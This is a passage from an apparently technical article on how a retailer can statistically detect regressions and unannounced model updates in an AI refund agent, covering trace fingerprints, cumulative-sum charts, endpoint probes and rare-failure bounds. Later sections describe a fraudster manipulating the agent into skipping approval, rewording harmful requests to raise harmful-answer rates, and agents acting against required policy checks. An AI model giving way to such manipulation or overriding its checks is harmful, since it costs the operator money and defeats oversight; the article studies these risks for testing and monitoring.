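| As in the row above, but the tasks stand for coding work in general, and the effect of the change varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points | 3.4 points | 0.24 |

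The drop is significant if the baseline is exact. If chance also affected the baseline, and all the runs are independent, the drop is significant at the 5% level only with about 6,000 baseline runs, which take four months to collect at 50 a day.

Repeating the same tasks helps because it removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. The assumption that these differences make up half of the variance is plausible, since coding agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. But the result applies only to those 50 tasks. Showing that Claude Code had become worse at programming in general would require more tasks, rather than thirteen more days on the same 50, because a change can help with some tasks and hurt with others.

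The thresholds MarginLab later published for Opus 4.6 seem to leave out the baseline's uncertainty. They were 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 runs and 2.3 for 1,400. At a pass rate of about 55%, independent runs would give thresholds of 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6 if the baseline were known exactly, and 19.5, 7.4 and 3.7 if the baseline had only as many runs as the period under test.

Even if the drop were real, you couldn't tell from the results what caused it. qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* explains that MarginLab always tests the latest release of Claude Code with the strongest available model. Announced updates therefore affect the results as much as silent ones. Anthropic introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it two days later, but to account for all the missing passes, that fault would have had to lower the pass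 rate by about 17 points on each of three days.

### Comparing whole traces

A pass rate records only whether each run passed or failed, so it can miss a change such as the agent no longer looking up earlier refunds. Comparing whole traces can reveal such a change, often in fewer runs.

Bhardwaj summarises each trace in a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers. They cover which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its reply was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. Hotelling's test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

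*T*² = [*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs of the two versions, *d* lists the difference in each measurement's average between them, and *S* describes how much the measurements vary and how closely they move together. Suppose the retailer measures only the number of tool calls, and the average falls from 3.0 to 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 runs of each version, *T*² = 25 × 0.2² / 0.5² = 4, just above the 5% threshold of about 3.9. When there are several measurements, *S* prevents double counting. For example, longer conversations also cost more, so a rise in both length and cost is weaker evidence than two unrelated changes.

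AgentAssay's experiments used 7,605 runs with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227. In the first 5,250 runs, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per run, so these were very short tasks. A second set of experiments compared several ways of checking for a regression:

| Method | Runs per check | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, pass rate only | 100 | 0% |
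| Sequential test, pass rate only | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| Full system, including stored traces | 0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj concludes that sequential testing reduces the number of runs by 78%, that fingerprints detect changes which pass rates miss, and that the full system costs nothing, but the results don't reliably support any of these conclusions. The agents' pass rate stayed at 100%, so the sequential test stopped after the same number of consecutive passes every time. It would need many more runs for an agent that fails one run in ten.

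A more serious problem is that the 86% is presented as power, the share of real changes that a test detects, but Bhardwaj hadn't deliberately changed the agents. The paper describes experiments with induced regressions as still in preparation. If nothing had changed, the 86% would be a false alarm rate. The full system can't have tested a new version, because it made no new runs, and the paper says that detecting a regression needs fresh runs of the new version; only the baseline can come from storage. Fingerprints may well be useful, but these experiments don't show how often they detect a real change or raise a false alarm.

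Badertdinov and Golubev's study of 143,209 coding-agent traces provides better evidence that traces contain information which pass rates miss. When GPT-5.5's reasoning effort rose from medium to extra high, with the same weights and harness, the average number of tool actions rose from 24.2 to 43.4. For Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the average rose from 31.3 at low effort to 54.4 at extra high, and the share of runs in which the model tried to inspect its work after the final edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. An integrator could notice a change of effort this large by counting tool calls, even if the provider never mentioned it.

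The researchers also compared 60 pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair used different models in the same harness, and their success rates were within one percentage point. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of the six measures, and 58 differed on three or more. Most updates are probably smaller changes than a switch to another company's model, so the retailer may not always see such clear differences.

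More actions aren't necessarily better or worse. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only 12.8. Comparing traces detects changes, but the retailer still has to read some of the traces to find out whether a change matters. The refund agent also typically makes only three or four calls per case, so the total is unlikely to change much. The share of payments the agent makes after looking up earlier refunds would be more informative.

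The retailer can also compare traces without building a fingerprint. It uses the measures of action mix and order from the previous section to calculate the average difference between two traces of the same case, first for pairs from the same version and then for pairs from different versions. It then randomly relabels whole days as "old" or "new" many times, recalculating both averages each time. If the real gap between the two averages is larger than 95% of the gaps from the random relabelling, the agent's behaviour has probably changed.

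### Choosing a cheaper set of tests

A company with hundreds of cases may not be able to afford to run all of them after every update. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of coding tasks that would give nearly the same score as the full set. Their best method starts from recent full runs and groups the tasks by whether the agent passed them, failed them or gave mixed results. It removes phrases that reveal the outcome, such as "tests passed", from the traces, which are the records of what the agent did. A language model then turns each trace into a list of numbers, so that similar traces get similar lists. The method picks the tasks in each group whose lists are closest to the group's average.

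The evaluation covered 31,779 traces from 58 runs, including repeats of the same agent, changes of model or settings, and different harnesses. Using a tenth of the tasks gave a median error below 5% and reduced token use over six runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million.

Much of the benefit came from grouping tasks by past results and then choosing at random within each group, which reduced the median error by 31% to 51% compared with choosing at random from all the tasks. Using the traces reduced the average error by only another 3% to 11%, but was more useful as protection against an unlucky draw. With random choice inside the groups, the largest error on any run was up to 14% for a typical draw and up to 35% for the worst. The trace method always picks the same tasks, and its largest error was 38% to 46% lower than that of an unlucky draw. A retailer without the means to analyse traces could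 group its cases by past results, draw a sample from each group and keep that sample.

An error of nearly 5% could still hide the five-point drop the retailer is looking for. The retailer should compare the small set's new score with the old score on the same cases, not with the full battery's score. This removes the error that comes from the choice of cases, but scores will still vary between runs, and running a tenth of the cases once each gives only a tenth of the data. The method also tends to select typical cases, so the retailer has to add the $260 coffee machine test and its other tests of forbidden actions by hand.

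The small set works best as a first check. If it shows a clear drop, the retailer can start investigating at once. Otherwise, the retailer runs the full battery. Because a false alarm can occur by chance at either stage, the retailer should use a threshold of 2.5% at each stage instead of 5%.

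## Watching for changes nobody announced

The comparisons in the previous section start from an announced update. The provider doesn't tell the retailer about a silent update, so the retailer has no date to start from and has to keep checking.

Developers' public announcements help only a little in detecting changes to a model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on what they publish about changes to models already in use. Eight keep a public changelog, but the entries cover new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Only two publish a central list of which fixed version each model alias currently points to. DeepSeek served ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the developer's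 safety report.

### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Suppose the retailer runs its battery every Monday and compares the result with the baseline at the 5% level. False alarms accumulate over the weeks, just as they do across 20 comparisons made at once. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Tests that share a baseline aren't quite independent, which lowers the 93% somewhat but makes the false alarms cluster, because if the agent did unusually well during the baseline run, every Monday will look a little worse by comparison.

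The retailer could divide the 5% by 52 and require a p-value below about 0.001. It would then need about 2.2 times as many runs each week to keep the same power. It would also still be judging each week's test without using the earlier ones. If the agent got slightly worse, the results might narrowly miss the threshold ten Mondays in a row, even though together they would be convincing.

### Adding up the evidence

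A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, accumulates evidence from successive checks. The retailer can use the scores from Wald's test in the previous section, where each pass subtracts 0.118 and each failure adds 0.693. It keeps a running total of these scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Otherwise, months of good results would push the total so low that a new fault would need months to bring it back up. If the retailer updates the chart once a day, an alarm threshold of 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365) keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average. The actual gap is usually much longer, so the retailer could simulate the chart with its baseline results and perhaps choose a lower threshold to detect faults sooner.

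E-values do a similar job by multiplication. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. It is like the payout on a fair $1 bet that something has changed. For the refund agent, each pass multiplies the stake by 8/9 and each failure doubles it. If the agent still passes 90% of runs, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. If the pass rate has fallen to 80%, the average multiplier is 1.11 and the stake tends to grow.

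*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from different times, unlike ordinary p-values, stay valid when multiplied. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product of the retailer's e-values ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the retailer can check the product every day and stop at any time.

Here are ten invented days with 20 runs a day. The agent gets worse after day 4.

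| Day | Failures in 20 runs | Cumulative sum (alarm at 5.9) | Product of e-values (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.66 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.36 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 5.25 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.95 | 55 |

Both methods signal a change on day 10. Five failures in one day would look significant on their own (p ≈ 0.04), but an unchanged agent has five or more failures on about 16 days a year.

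The two columns contain almost the same information, because −0.118 and 0.693 are the logarithms of 8/9 and 2. They differ because the product has no floor. By day 4 it has already shrunk to 0.05, and after a few good months it would be so close to zero that a real fault would take months to show. The retailer can avoid this by starting a new product every day and watching the largest one, which amounts to using the cumulative-sum chart. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the term e-detector for tools like this, which look for the moment of a change. With restarts, the retailer can no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. False alarms will eventually happen, and the threshold controls only how often.

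Both methods also depend on the old pass rate. If it was really 88% and not 90%, false alarms will be more frequent, so the retailer should use the lower end of the range that its baseline supports. Days with overloaded servers also cause false alarms, because runs on those days tend to fail together.

### Cheap probes of a model

Running 20 refund cases a day costs money and detects only changes large enough to affect the results. Researchers have developed much cheaper probes for model endpoints, the network addresses where programs send requests for a particular model. These probes use trivial prompts, so they can show that something has changed but not whether it matters.

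*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes the cheapest one. Along with each token, some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. The method works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Repeat the request, for example once an hour, and average the log probability of each candidate token.
3. Do the same for a later period.
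4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting weights or adding noise. The method's AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test on 100 algebra questions.

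At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs about $0.14 a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 pays for a single one-token request an hour, so the user must collect answers for a while before comparing two periods. The method could often detect a single step of extra training, even though one step would change hardly any refund decisions.

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints in the researchers' 2025 check returned log probabilities. Their second method, B3IT, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the first word of each answer. It uses prompts on which two next words are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises one tied word's internal score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that word's probability rises from 50% to about 51%, which nobody would notice, but at 0.01 it rises to more than 99%.

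To find such prompts, the user sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The user then picks five of these prompts and records 50 answers to each. For each later check, the user sends all five prompts three times and compares the answers with the stored ones. In the laboratory, B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, an older method explained below, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

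B3IT needs several prompts because a single prompt can seem to have settled on one word by chance. If two words are exactly tied, three answers will agree one time in four. All five prompts will do so together once in 1,024 checks. With hourly checks, repeated testing would still produce this result about eight times a year. When the researchers monitored real endpoints, they counted a change only if the answers stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least as long.

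Stability Monitor, from Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so nobody has to search for ties first. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. The system turns the first token of each answer into a list of numbers and calculates, for each prompt,

distance = 2 × (average gap between old and new answers) − (average gap among old answers) − (average gap among new answers)

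The system adds up the distances, computes a p-value by shuffling, and uses e-values to combine the p-values over time. Once the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system hourly on models they ran themselves. They switched to another model family, upgraded the version, replaced the serving software, stored the weights less precisely, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system detected all five changes and raised no false alarms. It detected four with the first fingerprint after the change, but the temperature change took 18 fingerprints.

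### Methods that need a trusted reference

The three probes above compare an endpoint with its past behavior, so they can't detect whether it was serving the wrong model from the start. Other methods compare the endpoint with a trusted copy of the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares an endpoint with either the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier time. The test collects about ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts from each source, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ. The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as less precise weights and hidden watermarks. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models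 in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an endpoint's answers with those of a copy of the model on the tester's own computers, so the test works only for open models. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy. The local copy then scores every answer by how highly it would have ranked each token. If both are the same model, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores for that prompt. The test caught many substitutions when the substitute's weights were stored in 4 bits, but missed most when they were stored in 8 bits.

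Zhu, Ye and colleagues also found that a harmless difference triggered the older test, model equality testing. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character. The test flagged that service every time, but only 21% of the time once the space was restored.

The newest of these methods, from October 2026, tests relays, which are companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour certain options, and these differ from model to model. The auditor first stores 5,000 answers from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. Each audit then sends five questions 50 times and compares how often each option comes up. An audit costs between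 $0.003 and $0.048. For each of four models studied in detail, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

| Method | Reference | Requests to the endpoint per check | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Same endpoint, earlier | 24 in the field survey, one an hour | Log probabilities |
| B3IT | Same endpoint, earlier | 15 | Temperature at or near zero, visible first word |
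| Stability Monitor | Same endpoint, earlier | 800 | Short answers, to keep costs low |
| Model equality testing | Published weights, or same endpoint earlier | About 250 | None beyond the text |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Local copy of the model | 100 | Published weights |
| Relay audit | Trusted endpoint | 250 | 5,000 stored answers |

### What monitoring has found

The largest field survey, which produced the 37 suspected changes mentioned in the first section, used log probability tracking. It sampled the 189 endpoints, which belonged to 10 providers, every hour and found the changes on 29 of them, for an overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. It counted a change only when the difference between one day's answers and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so it probably missed many smaller changes.

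Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the weights are public and fixed. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as the closed ones, each closed endpoint changed about 0.3 times per year and each open one about 1.1 times. The lower rate is based on only three changes, so the true ratio is uncertain. The survey found no change in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

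In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

B3IT flagged changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes this as a silent redirection "though with a public announcement". A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

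Some detected changes are harmless. When Stability Monitor flagged the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. In one of the survey's 37 cases, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits up text. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm with almost every fingerprint in November 2025, and if an endpoint always varies that much, its users learn very little from another alarm.

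### How far this carries over to agents

The retailer can't use most of these methods on its refund agent. The chat window returns no log probabilities and has no temperature setting, so B3IT loses the source of its sensitivity. The agent also probably starts every reply with "Hello" or "Thanks." Even on ordinary endpoints, B3IT failed for two models on Amazon's service because the service hid the reasoning at the start of each answer.

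If the provider reveals which model it rents, the retailer could test that model directly at the developer's endpoint. That costs little, but it would miss every change to the harness, as it would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The provider may also reach the model through another company's servers, where the model could behave differently.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to what an agent does. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such choices repeated 50 times each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Adding system prompts to five unchanged models caused a false alarm in only 1 of 15 tests, compared with 10 for model equality testing and 8 for the rank-based test.

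This is an advantage for someone who only wants to know which model is running, but a drawback for the retailer, which may need to notice a new system prompt. The retailer also can't offer the provider's agent a set of invented tools.

In Miao and colleagues' tests, moderate changes to the instructions, such as a request to answer in lowercase, made the relay audit flag DeepSeek's unchanged model at least 99% of the time. These are false alarms for an auditor looking for a dishonest relay, but the retailer could use the same sensitivity to detect changes in its agent. It could repeatedly ask the agent a question that a customer might plausibly ask, such as "Should I get the kettle in red, blue or green? One word, please." The question passes through the provider's whole harness, so a change in either the model or the system prompt may shift the mix of colours. The answers need to vary to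 begin with, so the retailer should try a few such questions and keep the one with the most even split.

A colour question doesn't test how the agent handles refunds, and it can't reveal a fault that appears late in a long conversation. It could also miss an update that reaches only some customers. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini on a share of requests. AgentProv detected the switch when 40% of requests still went to GPT-4o, but not when half did. When Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, asking 24 questions a day would have given the retailer an 18% chance of encountering it on a given day. At the fault's 16% peak, the chance would have been 98%. Since such routing can keep sending an account to the same server, the retailer should spread its questions over several test accounts.

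### A schedule for the refund agent

A workable schedule runs a cheap probe often, a small battery daily and the full battery when there is a reason to. The costs below assume that the provider passes on what it pays for tokens. Miao and colleagues list GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in September 2026. If the harness adds 4,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions to every request, the colour question costs about 0.8 cents, nearly all of it for those added tokens. A probe that costs cents a year on a bare model therefore costs much more on an agent. An 800-request fingerprint would cost about $6.50.

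A refund case might take five model calls, which comes to about 5 cents. Another cent covers the simulated customer.

| When | What the retailer runs | Yearly number | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | One colour question | 8,760 questions | $72 |
| Every day | 20 test cases, once each | 7,300 runs | $438 |
| After an alarm or a notice, say 12 times a year | All 100 cases, four times each | 4,800 runs | $288 |
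| After a change the retailer accepts, say 4 times a year | A new baseline of 100 cases, ten times each | 4,000 runs | $240 |

The tests cost about $1,040 a year in total, so paying employees to read the traces will probably cost more. If the provider charged a flat $0.50 per conversation, the same schedule would cost about $12,400. The retailer could reduce that by asking the colour question a few times a day instead of every hour.

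The hourly question is the quickest check for large changes. A week gives 168 answers. If the stored baseline has 1,000 answers, that is enough to detect a shift of about 12 percentage points in the share of the most common colour four times out of five. The retailer should feed the answers into a sequential test as they arrive rather than run a new significance test every week.

The daily battery tests refund decisions with twenty cases, which is within the 10 to 50 that *Adaptive auditing* reports as common advice for a test suite. The retailer should include refunds, refusals and referrals, and prefer cases that the agent sometimes fails. The cumulative-sum chart above would take about a week on average to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, and about four weeks to detect a fall to 85%. If the agent pays $260 without approval even once, the retailer should investigate the same day, whatever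 the chart shows.

The retailer can also use its logs from real conversations at no extra cost. It can chart the share of payments that follow a lookup of earlier refunds, or the share of cases that the agent refers to employees. These figures also move when the customers change, for example after Christmas, so a shift is a reason to run the battery but isn't by itself evidence that the agent has changed.

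If any of these checks raises an alarm, or the provider sends a notice, the retailer runs the full battery. Given the run-to-run variation calculated earlier, comparing 400 new runs with a 1,000-run baseline would detect a drop of about 5.5 points four times out of five. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend grouping such tests by type of risk, because they found that targeted tests can reveal regressions that don't show up in overall scores. They also propose blocking an update until it passes the tests, but the retailer can do this only if the provider lets it stay on the old version.

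The retailer needs a new baseline after each change it accepts, or the chart will keep raising the same alarm. It should also keep the original baseline. Five accepted drops of two points each would leave the agent ten points worse than when the retailer first approved it, and only a comparison with the original would show the full loss.

Before starting, the retailer should check whether its contract allows this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Cohere, which came second in their transparency ranking, bans benchmarking explicitly. The retailer should get written permission from the provider because it will send test requests every hour of the year, even though it isn't building a rival product.

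## What a run without failures proves

Suppose the retailer has run 300 tests and the agent hasn't made any bad refunds. The agent may never make one, or it may make one occasionally and just not have done so yet. The retailer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

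(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it hasn't yet harmed a patient.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. At 2,000 requests a month, the agent could still be making 20 bad refunds a month. At a larger shop with 10,000 requests a day, it could be making 100 a day.

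The 1% is a cautious upper limit, and a best guess would be lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a limit in further calculations can lead to bad decisions. If the retailer had considered every failure rate equally likely before testing, its average estimate after 300 clean runs would be about 0.33%. Another common neutral starting point gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known, which for the retailer would include the previous version's record.

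The rule applies only to a record with no failures. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The retailer can't ignore that failure and wait for 300 clean runs in a row, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will produce such a streak after about 1,900 runs on average.

### What certainty costs

The same calculation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once. The costs below use the earlier estimate of 6 cents a run.

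| Aim | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| See a 1-in-100 failure at least once | 300 | $18 |
| See a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once | 3,000 | $180 |
| See a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once | 30,000 | $1,800 |
| Detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 of each version | $2,820 |

The last row uses the sample-size formula for comparing two versions, with a two-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. If the provider charged $0.50 per conversation, 30,000 runs would cost about $15,000. Running the 20 test cases once a day would take four years to produce 30,000 conversations, while the larger shop's customers would produce that many in three days.

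*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how strongly a clean record favours one failure rate over another. A record of 520 clean tests is nearly 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But the same record hardly distinguishes 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000, because it is 77% as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000. Even 100,000 clean tests can't favour one rate by two to one over a rate twice as high if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets.

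### Repeated cases and unfamiliar requests

The rule of three assumes the runs are independent and the tests resemble real use. The retailer's 300 runs may be 100 cases run three times each. If failure depends entirely on the case, the second and third runs add no information, so the bound is 3%. Developers' published results can have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) discusses an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task, and warns against treating them as independent trials. It adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't state the number of trials or how it rounded the result.

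Multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes is also risky. Suppose a bad payment requires two mistakes, each of which occurs in 1% of runs. If they are independent, both will occur in one run in 10,000. If a single server fault causes both, they will occur together in one run in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which one hidden condition decides the outcome of every attempt.

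A persistent customer is more dangerous than a single test suggests. Suppose a fraudster must first persuade the agent to accept a false delivery date and then get it to skip the approval, and each attempt at either step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the start, the chance of completing both steps within 100 attempts is about 1 in 10,000. If the false date stays in the agent's memory, the chance is about 1 in 200.

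The tests may also leave out something that real customers do. If 2% of customers pay partly with a gift card and the agent always refunds them wrongly, tests without gift cards won't reveal the failure. The wording of a request can also affect how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, rewording raised the small model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The retailer can reduce the risk of such gaps by drawing test requests at random from recent chats, but failures tied to a particular condition, such as a long-idle session, need their own tests.

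### Concentrating tests on risky requests

A payment above $200 without approval can happen only on an order worth more than $200. If such orders make up 5% of refund requests, 300 randomly chosen requests will include about 15 of them. The retailer would learn far more by running all 300 tests on large orders. If none failed, the bound would be 1% for large orders and 0.05% for all requests. Getting the 0.05% bound from random requests would take 6,000 runs without a failure.

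When failures can happen anywhere, the retailer has to correct for testing some requests more often than others:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes, *P*ᵢ is how often that kind of request occurs in real use, and *Q*ᵢ is how often it occurs in the tests. Suppose large orders make up 5% of real requests but half of the 300 tests, and there are three failures, all on large orders. Each failure has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. Without the weights, it would be 1%.

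*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) shows how much the choice of test cases can distort the measured success rate if the tester doesn't correct for it. On SWE-bench Verified, the tester could run only a fifth of the tasks. Choosing them by an AI model's judgement of difficulty gave a median error of 25.8 percentage points in the success rate, compared with 3.3 for choosing them at random.

If nobody knows which requests are risky, a program can search for them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method runs a batch of problems, makes the values that appeared in failures more likely in the next batch, and repeats this ten times. It always includes some ordinary problems, and it weights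 the results as above.

At best, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. This was with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes most of the random errors. With four answers, the method needed almost as many runs as random testing on the same problem. The refund agent answers each customer once, so its failures may be too scattered for the method to help much.

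Testing too few of the supposedly safe requests is also dangerous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can become very unstable when the tests rarely reach some of the failures. If only ten of the retailer's 300 tests used orders of $200 or less, one failure among them would add 9.5 percentage points to the estimated rate.

Someone with access to the model itself can estimate rare failure rates from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the unaltered models would give such answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires the model's weights. The methods in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in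 Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also rely on the model's internals, which the retailer can't see.

### Counting near misses

An agent can reach a correct outcome while skipping a required check, such as looking up earlier refunds. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls such an outcome a near miss. Near misses can be common. *PolicyGuide* (2026) compared two safeguards on simulated retail tasks. In the runs that passed, 80 of 169 changes to the records lacked a required lookup with one safeguard, and 59 of 170 did with the other.

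Near misses are more frequent than failures, so a tester who counts them can detect a change in the agent sooner. Suppose the refund agent skips the lookup in 10% of runs, and one in 100 of those customers has already had a refund, so the agent pays twice in one run in 1,000. If an update increases skipped lookups to 20% of runs, the rate of double payments also rises, to one in 500. The retailer needs about 196 runs of each version to detect the change in skipped lookups, but about 23,500 to detect the change in double payments.

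Near misses help estimate the risk of failure only while the link between the two stays the same. An agent might skip the lookup only for new customers, who have no earlier refunds, so near misses would overstate the risk. It might also look up the earlier refund and pay anyway, which a count of skipped lookups would miss. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long policy documents, found that agents often carried out a required check and then acted against the result.

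### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that testers haven't yet seen. A request can have a small probability of causing a failure even if the model handles it correctly every time someone tries it. If testers can measure that probability for each request, they may be able to use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the worst requests in a much larger set will be.

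The method converts each request's failure probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line,

ln(share of requests scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

and extends the line to rarer requests. Suppose one refund request in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. A line through those two points predicts that one request in 10,000 will be above about 5%, and one in 100,000 above about 13%.

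To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four models, they calculated the probability that each request would produce a particular sentence of instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

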